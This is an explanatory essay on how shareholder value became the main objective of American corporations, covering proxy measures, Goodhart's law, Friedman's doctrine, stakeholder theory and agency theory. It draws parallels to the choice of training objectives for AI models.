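# How shareholder value became the objective of corporations, and what it implies for AI objectives

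## Companies, their objectives and the measures that stand in for them

Shareholder value is the worth of a company to the people who own its shares. Investors and managers usually measure it by the share price plus dividends, the cash a company pays out to its owners. Shareholder value has been the main objective of large American companies since the 1980s. The doctrine behind it, shareholder primacy, holds that managers should run a company for its shareholders and weigh other people's interests only as they affect shareholders. A generation earlier, executives at such companies described their job as balancing the claims of several groups, and many took little interest in the share price.

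The history of shareholder value is relevant to AI because developers similarly choose a measure that only approximates what they want and train models to score well on it. Comparing the two cases requires some terms from company law and the study of measurement.

### Who owns a public company and who runs it

A public company is one whose shares anyone may buy and sell, usually on a stock exchange. A share is a unit of ownership that normally gives its holder a vote and a claim on whatever the company pays out. Shareholders elect the directors, who form the board. The board appoints the executives, headed by the chief executive, and is supposed to supervise them as they run the business day to day. Stakeholders are all the people a company's conduct affects, including shareholders, workers, customers, lenders, suppliers and neighbours.

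A share option (in America, a stock option) is a right to buy a share later at a price agreed in advance, so it gains value as the share price rises. In a buyback, a company buys its own shares, which gives cash to the shareholders who sell and leaves fewer shares in circulation.

Shareholders formally have ultimate authority over a company. *Corporate Governance since the Managerial Capitalism Era* (Cheffins, 2015) explains that in most large American companies since the middle of the twentieth century, no single shareholder has owned enough to enforce that authority. Small investors held most of the shares in the 1950s and 1960s, and they lacked both the desire and the skill to intervene. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means had described this condition in 1932 as the separation of ownership and control. It gives salaried executives considerable freedom and leaves others unsure how to judge whether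 they are using it well.

### Why organizations use proxies

A proxy objective is a measurable target that someone pursues in place of something harder to measure. Schools, for example, use test scores to judge how well they educate pupils, and universities count publications to judge the quality of their research.

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) offers a general description that fits companies, brains and AI systems. A "regulator" pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting "agents" according to a proxy, which is some output of theirs that it can observe. Neither the regulator nor the agents have to be people. Inside a company, head office is the regulator, the divisions are the agents, and quarterly returns may be the proxy. One level up, the company itself is an agent, the market is the regulator, profit is the proxy, and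 the goal is the general prosperity that markets are supposed to serve. So whether a given number counts as the goal or as a proxy depends on whose point of view one takes. John and colleagues mention increasing shareholder value as an example of a simple, explicit goal, which it is for an investor, though for society at large it can only be a proxy.

People often pursue a proxy because they cannot observe the real goal, such as prosperity, education or the health of a business thirty years from now. A perfect proxy would have to account for all the consequences of an action, which nobody can foresee. A decision-maker who wants to choose consistently also has to rank the options from better to worse, which ultimately means putting them on one scale. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, adds that a measure used in ongoing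 competition has to be available in time to settle the competition, so it leaves out whatever becomes known only later. In his example, quarterly earnings reports predictably draw attention to results that arrive within the quarter.

A single number also lets shareholders who never visit a factory check a company's performance by comparing this year's figure with last year's or a rival's. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, credits measurement with improvements in business, medicine and education, but warns that what is easy to measure is rarely what is important.

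### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the principle that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities break down once a government relies on them for control. Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar wording, according to *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*.

In the 2000s, the British government wanted patients to see a family doctor promptly, so it set a target of an appointment within 48 hours. According to Ward, in *The patient will see you now*, many practices then took bookings only for the same day or the next. Patients who wanted to come in the following week had to ring back nearer the time, and could not plan time off work. A practice could therefore meet the target while becoming harder to use. The prime minister, Tony Blair, was visibly surprised when members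 of the public told him about this on television.

John and colleagues name two conditions that produce this pressure. The score must have consequences for the agents, and some ways of raising it must serve the goal less well than others. Complicated systems have many such ways, and they often seem to be easier than the ones that also serve the goal.

Nobody has to cheat for this to happen. Manheim points out that height and basketball skill go together, yet the best few players among very tall people are unlikely to be the very tallest. Somebody who picked a team purely by height would do well at first and badly at the extreme, without a single player having gamed anything. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) puts the same thought into mathematics for AI training. Write $G$ for how well a candidate model serves the true goal, $M$ for its measured score, and $\xi$ for the discrepancy, so that

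$$M = G + \xi.$$

We now keep only the candidates whose $M$ exceeds some threshold, and we keep raising the threshold. A candidate can have a high $M$ because of a high $G$ or a high discrepancy $\xi$. If very large discrepancies are common enough compared with very large values of $G$, the remaining candidates are increasingly those with the largest discrepancies. The correlation between $M$ and $G$ among them then shrinks towards zero, and further selection no longer improves $G$. In the worse case the correlation turns negative, and each further increase in $M$ lowers the expected value of $G$.

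Taken literally, however, Goodhart's law is too strong. John and colleagues stress that the failure is often partial, with the measure tracking the goal less closely but still to some extent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise warns against concluding that every proxy becomes harmful, or that stronger optimization always makes results worse. The outcome depends on the measure, the options available to whoever is pursuing it, and the environment. A correlation between proxy and goal observed before anyone optimized for the proxy is weak evidence that it will hold afterwards, so the proxy needs to be tested under the pressure it will face.

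Competition can also limit proxy failure. John and colleagues argue that a proxy stays closer to the goal when the regulator is itself under pressure to get results, since a head office that rewards the wrong thing may lose business to one that does not. They expect proxy failure to last longest and be most extensive in human institutions whose regulators face few constraints.

### Objectives in companies and in AI models

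An AI model is a computer program containing a very large number of adjustable values. To train it, developers repeatedly have it produce outputs, score them on a chosen measure, and alter the values slightly to improve the score. The measure and the training material shape the model's resulting behaviour, which nobody writes in by hand.

An optimizing system is any person, organization, market or program that selects actions by how well they score on an objective. Training an AI model is one example. A company is another, to the extent that its managers choose among projects by expected profit, or that investors move money towards the companies with the best returns. An optimizing system doesn't have to be conscious or malicious, or have a single mind in charge, which a large company hardly has.

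A misspecified objective leaves out or misweighs something that its designers, or the people affected, care about. A sales bonus that ignores whether customers later return the goods is misspecified. So is the objective of a recommendation model that learns to maximize clicks and viewing time, if the company that runs it wanted people to be well entertained. Some proxies are misspecified in ways that hardly matter, such as a thermometer reading that stands in for the warmth of a room. Misspecification does harm when the omission is large and the system optimizes the objective effectively.

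### How large American companies were run before 1980

Historians call the decades after the Second World War the era of managerial capitalism, because salaried executives had replaced founders, families and bankers in running big companies. Englander and Kaufman (2004), in *The End of Managerial Ideology*, describe how these executives justified their position by presenting themselves as neutral, honest brokers among the groups with a claim on the company. Unlike a founding family or a large investor, a professional who had climbed the company's ladder on merit supposedly had no stake of their own to protect. The broker's task was to reach a bargain that "satisficed" each group. The economist Herbert Simon used that word for settling on what is good enough instead of searching for the maximum.

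According to the historian John (2021), in *After Managerial Capitalism*, lawmakers, business leaders and journalists broadly agreed that the largest companies owed something to employees, customers and the towns where they operated, as well as to shareholders. Berle (1962), in *A New Look at Management Responsibility*, argued that big business had a right to exist only under a tacit social contract that obliged its managers to accept certain responsibilities. When the Committee for Economic Development, a forum of executives and academics, issued guidelines on the subject, Time magazine called the idea of a duty beyond profit commonplace, though far from universally accepted.

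On this view, companies owed shareholders an adequate return. The management writer Peter Drucker observed in 1980 that most businesses treated shareholders as one more constituency, to be given a minimum acceptable return (Cheffins, 2021, *Stop Blaming Milton Friedman!*). In 1981 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, similarly said that shareholders must receive a good return and that other groups must get appropriate attention.

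Cheffins collects a good deal of evidence that executives never stopped caring about profit. Drucker himself wrote in 1954 that American managements were certainly "profit-conscious". The economist Shorey Peterson noted in 1965 that managers' reputations depended on balance sheets and earnings per share, which analysts watched. Lawyers of the period commonly told directors that they owed their duty to the shareholders, citing a 1919 judgment against the Ford Motor Company. The legal historian Harwell Wells finds little sign that managers in the 1950s ran their companies for several constituencies, or cared less about profit than managers before or after them.

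A company's stated objective can differ from its operative objective, the one its decisions in fact serve. Speeches and association statements are good evidence of the stated objective but poor evidence of the operative one, for which interviews about how executives made decisions are more useful. Gordon Donaldson and Jay Lorsch, of Harvard Business School, interviewed top executives at a dozen leading companies for a book they published in 1983. The executives' first priority was the survival of the company, in which they had invested themselves "psychologically and professionally". None was very concerned about the current market value of the shares. Putting survival first is less noble than stewardship, but it is also far from maximizing shareholder value. Taken together, the evidence most likely means that profit mattered a great deal and the share price rather little.

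Pay and supervision gave executives few reasons to think otherwise. Companies granted stock options in the 1950s, but Englander and Kaufman explain them mainly as a way to avoid high income-tax rates. The value of chief executives' options fell by two-thirds between 1955 and 1973. Boards seldom asked hard questions. In 1960, one company chairman complained to the *Wall Street Journal* that too many boards passed their resolutions all at once and spent the meeting on "shooting, fishing, and women".

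On Cheffins's account, managers were restrained mostly by their circumstances: strong unions, cautious banks, close regulation of key industries, and a corporate culture that favoured loyal bureaucrats over risk-takers. Limited foreign competition made it comfortable to hold a steady course. That comfort also allowed executives to acquire lavish headquarters and company aeroplanes and, in the 1960s, to assemble sprawling conglomerates that their successors broke up in the 1980s. They probably also paid too little attention to costs, new products and what customers wanted. An executive who is balancing several interests can explain almost any result as a concession to one of them. The economist Edward Mason had seen the underlying weakness in 1959, when he warned that managers with no well-defined responsibility to anyone had room for abuse.

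Cheffins finds that Milton Friedman's 1970 essay, which told executives to make as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom, did little to change their priorities for more than a decade. Those priorities changed in the mid-1980s, with a wave of hostile takeovers, in which buyers took control of companies against the wishes of their boards.

The share price addressed Mason's worry about vagueness because it was a single public number that anyone could hold a manager to. Like any proxy, it was incomplete, which need not be serious, since people can replace a faulty measure. But Braganza observes that systems built on proxies often stay stable long after their faults are common knowledge. He calls this lock-in, and his examples include standardized tests and the ranking of scientific journals. Even a measure that people know is imperfect may be hard to replace once they have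 built their pay, careers and markets around it.

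## What shareholder value measures and what it stands in for

A company could in principle pursue any of these objectives, which run from the broadest to the narrowest:

1. the welfare of everyone the company affects
2. the welfare of its shareholders
3. the long-run value of the company
4. today's share price
5. this quarter's earnings per share, meaning the quarter's profit divided by the number of shares

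Each objective on the list can be a proxy for the one above it, but pursuing a lower objective advances the higher ones only under certain conditions.

### From everyone's welfare to the quarter's earnings

*The New Corporate Governance* (Hart and Zingales, 2022) explains why raising shareholder value would hurt nobody in an idealized economy. Suppose competition is so strong that no company can affect prices, and anyone who is harmed is compensated. An increase in one company's value then makes its shareholders richer and leaves everyone else as well off as before. The same is true if contracts perfectly protect workers, customers, suppliers and lenders from the company's decisions. Shareholder value would then equal the company's whole contribution to society, because if the company vanished, its shareholders would lose that amount and nobody else would lose anything.

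Externalities break this link. An externality is an unpriced cost or benefit to people outside a transaction. In 1984 the chemical company DuPont chose to pollute the Ohio River with PFOA, a toxic substance, rather than invest in incineration. A tax equal to the damage would have repaired the link, because DuPont would then have paid for the harm its pollution did to others. *Shareholder Wealth Maximization and Social Welfare* examines the whole argument by utilitarian standards and concludes that maximizing shareholder wealth is only weakly connected to social welfare.

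A company's long-run value is the value today of all the cash it will ever produce for its investors. Later cash counts for less because money in hand can earn a return. At 8% a year, $100 due in ten years is worth about $46 now. This value tracks shareholders' welfare if all they want from the company is the money it pays them. Hart and Zingales give the example of Costco, an American retailer that uses antibiotics in raising chickens. The practice is profitable, but it also contributes to antibiotic resistance, which may harm a shareholder's health or the profits of other companies they own. Someone who holds shares in every airline has a different reason to look beyond a single company, because they gain if the airlines compete less. By one estimate, such common ownership raised American fares by 3% to 7%, though later researchers attributed the pattern to the airlines' market shares.

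Today's share price is a good guide to long-run value if investors forecast accurately, but sometimes they don't. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, after investors had badly overestimated what many technology companies would earn. *Governance and Stakeholders* counts such swings in sentiment among the weaknesses of the usual case for maximizing shareholders' wealth.

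Earnings per share can stand in for the share price or for long-run value only if the accounts are honest. The energy company Enron reported healthy profits while it kept large debts off its books, and went bankrupt in December 2001. Honest accounts can also mislead if this quarter's profit is a poor guide to later profits. The law professor Lynn Stout argued that the most reliable way to raise next quarter's earnings is often to defer maintenance, cut safety corners or reduce customer support, as Sivasubramaniam, an editor at her publisher, reports. Her claim about managers is an assertion without data, but skipping a repair does raise this quarter's profit by the full cost of the repair, while the cost of the breakdown falls in a later quarter.

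Small gaps accumulate along the chain. Suppose each measure has a correlation of 0.8 with the one above it, and the errors at each step are unrelated. The correlation between earnings per share and the welfare of everyone affected is then $0.8^4$, or about 0.41. The figures are invented, and real errors may well be related. Still, every step can be a defensible approximation even when the final measure is a rather poor guide to the objective at the top.

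### Friedman on other people's money

Most defenders of shareholder value accept that companies affect other people, but argue that executives are the wrong people to decide what to do about those effects. *A Friedman doctrine* (Friedman, 1970) starts from the premise that an executive is an employee of the company's owners, who generally want profit.

Suppose the executive cuts pollution by more than the law requires or the company's interest justifies. If this lowers returns, the executive is spending the shareholders' money, and if it raises prices or lowers wages, the customers' or employees' money. Any of these people could have spent the money on the same cause themselves. By deciding for them, the executive in effect levies a tax and chooses how to spend the proceeds, which are tasks for a government, checked by elections and courts. Friedman added that the executive may not even do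 any good, because skill in running a company does not make anybody an expert on, say, inflation.

Friedman's position was less strict than its reputation. He accepted that a large employer might pay for amenities in a small town to make recruiting easier, though he disliked calling this social responsibility. He also accepted that people may set up a corporation for another purpose, such as running a hospital. The claim that shareholders want money is therefore an empirical generalization, and it may be false of particular shareholders.

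Stout (2012) attacked this generalization in *The Shareholder Value Myth*. She denied that shareholders own the corporation, that they employ its directors as agents, and that "the shareholder" has one set of interests. Shareholders may plan to sell within weeks or in decades, and may hold shares in one company or hundreds. Many, but not all, would give up some profit for the company to behave ethically. Investors in a new venture want it to make promises that win the loyalty of workers and customers, but may later want it to break those promises for profit.

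Some of these differences are more damaging than others. If share prices were accurate, long-term and short-term investors would mostly agree about what the company should do, since a good investment would raise the price at once and both would gain. Stout's point about time horizons therefore depends on mispricing. The disagreements about conscience and about other holdings would remain even if prices were perfectly accurate.

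Some evidence suggests that shareholders care about more than money. Hart and Zingales cite votes in 2021 in which 81% of DuPont's shareholders supported disclosure of its plastic pollution, and 64% of ExxonMobil's wanted the company to explain how its lobbying fitted the goals of the Paris climate agreement. But disclosure costs a company little, and some of those voters may have been worried about financial risk. Hart and Zingales also cite more direct evidence from a 1998 study, which found that privately held wine producers served the wishes of their main owners and did not simply maximize profit.

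Friedman's argument also assumes that shareholders can pursue their other aims separately. This is plausible for charity. If shareholders want to support the Sierra Club, an environmental group, the company can pay them a larger dividend and each can donate. Hart and Zingales call this idea the "Friedman separation theorem", and they argue that it fails when the harm is part of how the company makes its product. It would be very costly for individual shareholders to collect DuPont's plastic waste. They could pool their money to pay DuPont to produce less, but each would prefer to let the others pay.

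Defaulting to profit in such cases also favors some shareholders over others. Hart and Zingales agree that reducing the waste makes shareholders who only want money worse off, but leaving it in place does the same to those who wanted it reduced. They make the same point about Elon Musk's decision to provide satellite internet to Ukraine through SpaceX. The decision cost minority investors money, but refusing would have left Musk and any other shareholder who put helping Ukraine first worse off.

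Friedman's remaining defence is that governments should deal with harms like these, and that people who want companies to act instead have failed to persuade a majority of citizens. According to Kovvali's *Stark Choices for Corporate Reform* (2023), corporate law scholars have for decades held the orthodox view that companies should seek returns and governments should regulate everything else. Kovvali's later article, *Government Failure and Corporate Reform* (abstract on Legal Theory Blog, 2026), finds that even critics of shareholder primacy tend to accept a version of this view, in that they want companies to look after workers and the environment because governments have failed to. Kovvali thinks this reasoning is incomplete. A government that declines to regulate may be reflecting real disagreement among voters, which would support Friedman's argument. But even an ideal government has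 limited tools, and in matters such as speech and personal dignity it often cannot intervene or offer an adequate remedy, so some effects of corporate decisions would remain unregulated under any government.

### Illustration: a profit that shareholders would rather forgo

Suppose a company can legally make an extra 100 in profit by polluting a river. The pollution does 150 worth of harm to people downstream, and undoing it afterwards would also cost 150.

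On Friedman's view, the company should take the 100 and pay it out, and shareholders who care about the river can clean it up. The clean-up would cost them 150, whereas not polluting would have cost them only 100 in lost profit. If the clean-up cost 80, Friedman would be right, because the shareholders could restore the river and keep 20. So his argument fails when the company can prevent the harm more cheaply than anyone can repair it.

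Would shareholders actually vote to forgo the money? Hart and Zingales provide a simple model. Let $s$ be the fraction of the company that a shareholder owns, and let $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, be the weight that this shareholder gives to other people's welfare compared with their own. The shareholder votes against polluting if

$$-100s + \lambda\,[150 - 100(1-s)] > 0.$$

The first term is the shareholder's own loss. The bracket contains the benefit to the people downstream, minus the loss to the other shareholders. Rearranging gives

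$$\lambda > \frac{2s}{1+2s}.$$

A sole owner ($s = 1$) would give up the profit only if they cared about others at least two-thirds as much as about themselves. With ten equal shareholders the threshold drops to about 0.17, and with a hundred it is about 0.02. It drops because small shareholders give up very little by voting for the clean river, while the benefit to others stays large. In this model, shareholders never vote for a sacrifice that costs more than it is worth to others, so they would not give up 100 to prevent a harm of 80.

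When a company gives up profit to stop polluting a river, its market value falls, even if its owners wanted it to stop. Suppose the company was worth 1,000 with the extra profit and is worth 900 without it. An executive judged by the share price looks worse for doing what the owners wanted. An outsider with no interest in the river could also buy the whole company for 950, resume polluting and gain 50.

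Hart and Zingales therefore propose that companies should maximize shareholder welfare instead of market value, with shareholders voting on the trade-offs. They keep shareholder primacy and change only what managers should maximize. Shareholders would vote mainly when the company can do something that individuals cannot easily do or reverse. Index fund investors own pieces of hundreds of companies and can't study every ballot, so each could choose a ready-made set of voting guidelines, such as a climate or a Catholic one, and have a fund vote accordingly.

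The model works best when people agree about the facts and disagree only about how much to care. With an abortion pill, some shareholders would count wider access as a large benefit and others as a large harm. A majority vote still produces a decision, but Hart and Zingales admit that it may not maximize the shareholders' combined welfare. People who live downstream get no vote unless they own shares, so they depend on the shareholders' goodwill.

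### The claim to whatever is left

Another argument for putting shareholders first is that they have a strong reason to want the company run well. They are residual claimants, which means they receive what remains after the company has met its fixed obligations. Suppose a company takes in 1,000 and owes 900 to workers, suppliers and lenders, leaving 100 for shareholders. If better management raises receipts by 50 and the obligations stay the same, the shareholders' remainder grows by half, while everybody else receives what they were already due. A manager who tries to enlarge that remainder has to pay the others first.

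Hart and Zingales accept a version of this argument based on vulnerability. Workers and customers can leave, and contracts at least partly protect them and lenders. Shareholders have few contractual rights and can get out only by selling, perhaps at a low price if the company is badly run. Hart and Zingales say this is why the founders of most companies give the votes to shareholders.

Critics dispute how much of the remainder belongs to shareholders. In *Bad and Not-So-Bad Arguments for Shareholder Primacy*, Stout argued that shareholders are the sole residual claimants only when a company is bankrupt. While it is in business, they receive money from it only if the directors declare a dividend. *Micro-Symposium on Competing Theories of Corporate Governance* summarizes an alternative that Stout developed with Margaret Blair, the team production model, in which many groups bear the residual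 risk and the board's job is to balance their claims. For example, an employee who has spent ten years learning machinery that no other company uses also loses heavily if the company fails.

The European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI), a research network, presents an objection from finance textbooks. Suppose investors put up 100 and require a return of 8, and the project earns 20. The investors have a clear claim to the 8, but not obviously to the other 12. According to ECGI, founders, employees, customers or suppliers may have a better claim to the 12 than scattered public shareholders do.

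These objections weaken the idea that shareholders are entitled to the whole surplus. They weaken the argument about incentives less, because it only requires that shareholders gain and lose more than others when performance changes a little. When losses are large, however, shareholders cannot lose more than they paid for their shares, so lenders and injured outsiders bear the rest. Bruner argues that fundamental features of the corporation encourage excessive risk-taking and the shifting of costs onto others, and that reforms of the board or the stated purpose do not change those features.

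### One objective or several

In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001), the financial economist Michael Jensen defended shareholder value on logical grounds, arguing that a manager told to maximize several things at once has no usable objective. Suppose one plan yields $10 million in profit and 500 jobs, and another yields $12 million and 450 jobs. An instruction to maximize both profit and employment does not settle the choice, which depends on whether a job is worth more than $40,000 of profit. Until someone specifies that, the manager can justify either plan.

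Jensen wanted managers to maximize the total long-run market value of the company, including its debt as well as its shares. He thought they should treat workers and customers well to the extent that doing so adds to this value, and that governments should deal with externalities and monopolies. He also thought that maximizing quarterly earnings could destroy value.

Jensen's argument shows that a manager needs some rule for making trade-offs, but not that the rule has to be market value. "Maximize profit, and count each job as worth $50,000" is also a single objective, and a manager following it would choose the plan with 500 jobs. Supporters of stakeholder theory, which holds that directors should balance the interests of everyone affected, could answer Jensen by stating how much weight they give each interest.

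In *Shareholders and Stakeholders in Corporate Law* (abstract also on Legal Theory Blog, 2026), the law professor Robert Miller argues that stakeholder theory is "an empty placeholder" because it does not explain whose interests count or how to trade one person's gain against another's loss. In *Interpretations of Stakeholder Theory* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he tries to supply that explanation himself, starting with welfare economics.

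Suppose that the directors know how every stakeholder ranks the available plans. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method can always combine such rankings into a consistent collective ranking while meeting a few mild requirements. For example, the method must respect unanimous preferences, and it must not simply adopt one person's ranking. The directors therefore need to know how strongly people feel, on a scale that allows comparison between them. Most economists doubt that such a scale describes anything real. Even with one, the directors would have to choose a formula. Here are three plans with invented welfare scores for one worker and one customer:

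| Plan | Worker | Customer | Sum | Product | Worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 1 | **13** | 12 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 3 | 11 | **24** | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | **4** |

Adding people's scores selects plan A, multiplying them selects B, and looking only at the worst-off person selects C. Economists have used all three formulas, and choosing among them is a moral judgement. Miller doubts that boards could make that judgement by adopting a moral philosophy, since shareholders elect directors every year and would replace a board that gave up returns for principles they did not share. He also asks, as Friedman did, what would make directors' power legitimate if each followed their own conscience. Stakeholders could elect the directors, but Coca-Cola, for example, might then have to give customers a vote for every Coke they drink.

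Miller is right that an instruction to balance interests gives courts and investors little to check. But hospitals and governments make defensible trade-offs every day without an agreed formula for social welfare. A company can also pursue profit within fixed limits, such as a cap on emissions, without having to put a price on everything. And maximizing shareholder value still involves a moral judgement, because it gives other people's interests no weight of their own.

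The same difficulty arises among shareholders when they want different things. Walmart, for example, would have to decide what to do if some of its shareholders wanted it to stop selling guns and others did not, and Arrow's theorem applies to their votes as well (ProMarket, 2020). The share price avoids this problem because it measures only money, which everyone can add up. That makes it easy to use, but it leaves out the preferences that Stout and Hart and Zingales want companies to recognize.

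The best surviving argument for shareholder value may be that outsiders can observe it. ECGI calls it "conceptually problematic but observable", and suggests it could be the lesser evil if the better objective is so vague that insiders can use it to enrich themselves. Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, thinks the debate about corporate purpose is really about how much discretion managers should have. He finds that proposals to serve stakeholders often fail to limit that discretion and rely on a risky bet that the people in charge will be benevolent.

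## Agency costs: the theory that made managers the problem

Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that directors who manage other people's money will not watch over it with the "anxious vigilance" of partners managing their own. Jensen and Meckling opened *Theory of the Firm* (1976) with that passage, then worked out what the lack of vigilance costs and who pays for it.

Agency theory starts from a relationship in which a principal engages an agent to do something that involves making decisions on the principal's behalf. In a company, the shareholders are the principals and the managers are their agents. If both look after their own interests, the agent will sometimes make choices the principal would not have made. Agency costs are the value lost as a result, including the cost of guarding against such choices.

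### An owner sells half of a company

Suppose a founder owns and runs a company, and spends some of its money on perks such as a large office or contracts for friends. Every dollar spent this way lowers the company's value by a dollar. A sole owner bears the whole loss, so will spend a dollar on a perk only if it is worth at least a dollar to them. An owner who has sold 5% of the shares loses only 95 cents of each dollar spent, so will also spend a dollar on a perk worth 96 cents to them.

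Let $F$ be the company's spending on perks, $B(F)$ the benefit to the manager in dollars, and $a$ the share of the company that the manager has kept. The manager gains $B(F)$ and loses $aF$, so spending rises until the last dollar brings a benefit of exactly $a$:

$$B'(F) = a.$$

As an invented example, let $B(F) = 20\sqrt{F}$, so that each extra dollar of perks brings less pleasure than the one before. Then $B'(F) = 10/\sqrt{F}$, and the manager spends $F = 100/a^2$.

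| Share kept | Spending on perks | Benefit to manager | Benefit minus spending | Agency cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| 95% | 110.8 | 210.5 | 99.7 | 0.3 |
| 75% | 177.8 | 266.7 | 88.9 | 11.1 |
| 50% | 400 | 400 | 0 | 100 |

The agency cost is the shortfall from the 100 that a sole owner gains. Selling the first few shares adds almost nothing to this cost, but selling more raises it quickly, because the manager starts buying perks worth much less than they cost.

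Suppose the company would be worth 1,000 with no perks, and is worth 900 under a sole owner who spends 100 on them. A buyer who expected that spending to continue unchanged might pay 450 for half the company. The founder would then raise spending to 400, reducing the company's value to 600 and the buyer's half to 300. In Jensen and Meckling's model, buyers foresee this and offer only 300. The founder ends up with 300 in cash, shares worth 300 and perks worth 400, a total of 1,000. As sole owner, the founder had 1,100, made up of a company worth 900 and perks the founder valued at 200. The founder therefore bears the whole agency cost of 100. Selling makes sense only if having the cash is worth more to the founder than that loss, for example because it pays for an investment the founder could not afford alone.

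The company's market value has dropped by 300, but the founder enjoys 200 more in perks. Jensen and Meckling distinguish the gross agency cost, here 300, from the net cost of 100. Someone who looked only at the share value would think the loss was three times as large as it is.

Since the founder pays for the buyers' distrust, the founder has a reason to reduce it. Suppose an audit costing 30 would hold spending on perks to 144. Those perks are worth 240 to the founder, so the net gain is 96, which is 4 less than a sole owner's. The agency cost falls from 100 to 34, of which 30 is the cost of the audit and 4 is the loss from the excess perks it fails to prevent.

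Monitoring costs are what the principal spends to watch and restrain the agent. Bonding costs are what the agent spends to reassure the principal, for instance by commissioning an audit or accepting limits on their authority. The residual loss is the loss that remains despite both, and agency costs are the sum of all three. In the model, it makes no difference who pays the auditor, because buyers adjust the price they offer for the shares.

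Perks are easy to model, but Jensen and Meckling thought lost effort probably mattered more. A manager with a small stake in the company has less reason to take on the trouble and anxiety of finding new business or learning about a new technology.

Borrowing instead of selling shares creates agency costs of its own. No lender would put $100 million into a company in which the owner had invested $10,000, because the owner would be tempted to gamble, knowing that the lender would bear most of the loss if the gamble failed and that most of the gain would be the owner's if it succeeded. A manager who held the same fraction of the company's debt as of its shares would gain nothing by shifting wealth from lenders to shareholders, but Jensen and Meckling observed that this arrangement was uncommon in large companies.

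The model fits a founder selling shares much better than it fits a company like General Motors, whose managers never owned it. Jensen and Meckling counted this among the most serious limitations of their analysis and left it for a future paper. In the example above, spending on perks would grow without limit as the manager's stake approached zero, which does not happen. Hired managers also have to worry that rivals will take their jobs, or that someone will buy the company and run it differently.

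### Why owners hire managers at all

Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, explain that millions of people entrust their savings to hired managers, despite the costs, because of the benefits of specialization. If only managers may own a company, it has to choose managers who are rich and willing to bear risk, as well as good at the job. These owners also have much of their wealth in the company, which makes them wary of risky investments that would lower its costs. Outside shareholders can spread their money more widely. According to a study that Jensen and Meckling cite, dividing it equally among 40 randomly chosen American shares removes about 55% of the risk on average.

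Large companies also depend on detailed knowledge that is scattered among many people and hard to pass on. Those people need the authority to act on what they know, but somebody else has to check them. Fama and Jensen divide a decision into four steps: proposing it, approving it, carrying it out and judging the result. An engineer might propose a new production line and then build it, while the board approves the money and later compares the output with the forecast. They argue that this division of labour keeps agency costs low enough for outsiders to own the company. A corner shop can do without it because one person knows everything relevant and any other owners are perhaps relatives, who can easily watch how the shop is run.

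Their main evidence that the arrangement is efficient is that it has survived. They assume that the form of organization that survives is the one that delivers what customers want at the lowest price while covering its costs. But competition may not select for efficiency so reliably. As Jensen and Meckling had pointed out, it does not eliminate a company with high agency costs if its rivals' costs are just as high. A company can also reach the lowest price by polluting and leaving other people to bear the harm.

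### What the theory takes as given

Only the manager and the shareholders count in the model of the founder. One of its stated assumptions is that outside shareholders get only money from their shares, which Hart and Zingales later disputed.

Jensen and Meckling treat charitable donations and friendly relations with employees as perks, alongside air conditioning and thick carpets. They count such spending against the manager only beyond the point where it stops paying for itself, for example through better work. Past that point, their model measures the value of both a donation that saves lives and a thick carpet by how much the manager enjoys them.

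Agency theory can therefore explain why managers depart from an objective and how much the principal loses as a result, but it cannot show that the objective is right. The principal could equally be a charity that wants patients treated. If its hospital director bought a fleet of cars the hospital didn't need, the agency cost could be measured in patients left untreated. Jensen and Meckling stressed that agency problems also arise in universities, unions and governments.

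Jensen and Meckling described their approach as mainly "positive", meaning that they wanted to explain behaviour, not prescribe it, and they did not claim to have settled what companies are for. They saw a company as a legal fiction, a meeting point for contracts among investors, workers, suppliers and customers. They therefore thought it "seriously misleading" to ask what a company's objective should be, as if it were a person.

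Jensen and Meckling also warned that agency costs do not prove that public companies are wasteful, just as the cost of scarce iron ore does not prove that an economy is inefficient. Critics would have to show that a feasible alternative does better. Even so, ProMarket reports that people commonly credit Jensen and Meckling's paper with a forceful indictment of public companies.

### From a journal to the boardroom

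Jung and Dobbin (2016), in *Agency Theory as Prophecy*, argue that readers treated agency theory, which purported to describe how companies work, as a guide to how they should work. The theory caught on partly because the oil crisis and Japanese competition in cars and electronics had undermined confidence in American management in the 1970s. American executives were also used to getting their theories from economists, whereas German managers looked to engineers and Japanese managers to personnel experts.

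Jensen wrote for the *Harvard Business Review* as well as for academic journals. He joined Harvard Business School in 1985 and became a partner at the Monitor Group, a consultancy, in 2000. The theory also appealed to professional investors because it gave them grounds for challenging executives. CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, helped found the Council of Institutional Investors in 1985 and campaigned for more outside directors. Institutional investors were also gaining voting power as their shareholdings grew. In a sample of 736 large American companies, Jung and Dobbin found that institutions held 30% of the average company's shares in 1980 and 70% in 2005.

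Directors also came to see their job differently. Around 1980, they generally regarded their role as ceremonial and thought they should not cause trouble. Jung and Dobbin claim that once agency theorists described directors as monitors, many began to act that way.

The management scholar Sumantra Ghoshal feared the theory could change people for the worse by the same route. His 2005 article *Bad Management Theories Are Destroying Good Management Practices* traced many of the worst excesses of recent management to ideas from business schools. Unlike a wrong theory about the sun, a wrong theory about managers can change the managers who believe it. Students who learn that managers are selfish and need watching may come to see selfishness as normal and feel less responsible for what they do. Ghoshal thought business schools could help prevent future Enrons mainly by stopping much of what they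 were doing.

This mechanism is plausible, but in his article Ghoshal argued for it without measuring what courses do to students. People who already care a lot about money may be more likely to choose business school. Economists have since looked for an effect of the training by studying the wages that business-trained managers pay.

After the financial crisis of 2008, Raymond Fisman and Rakesh Khurana likewise blamed business schools, saying that theories of shareholder maximization were the "staple fare" of their courses for managers. Klein (2008) objected in *It Was Only a Matter of Time* that they had overlooked many other failures, including loose monetary policy, lax lending standards and government guarantees.

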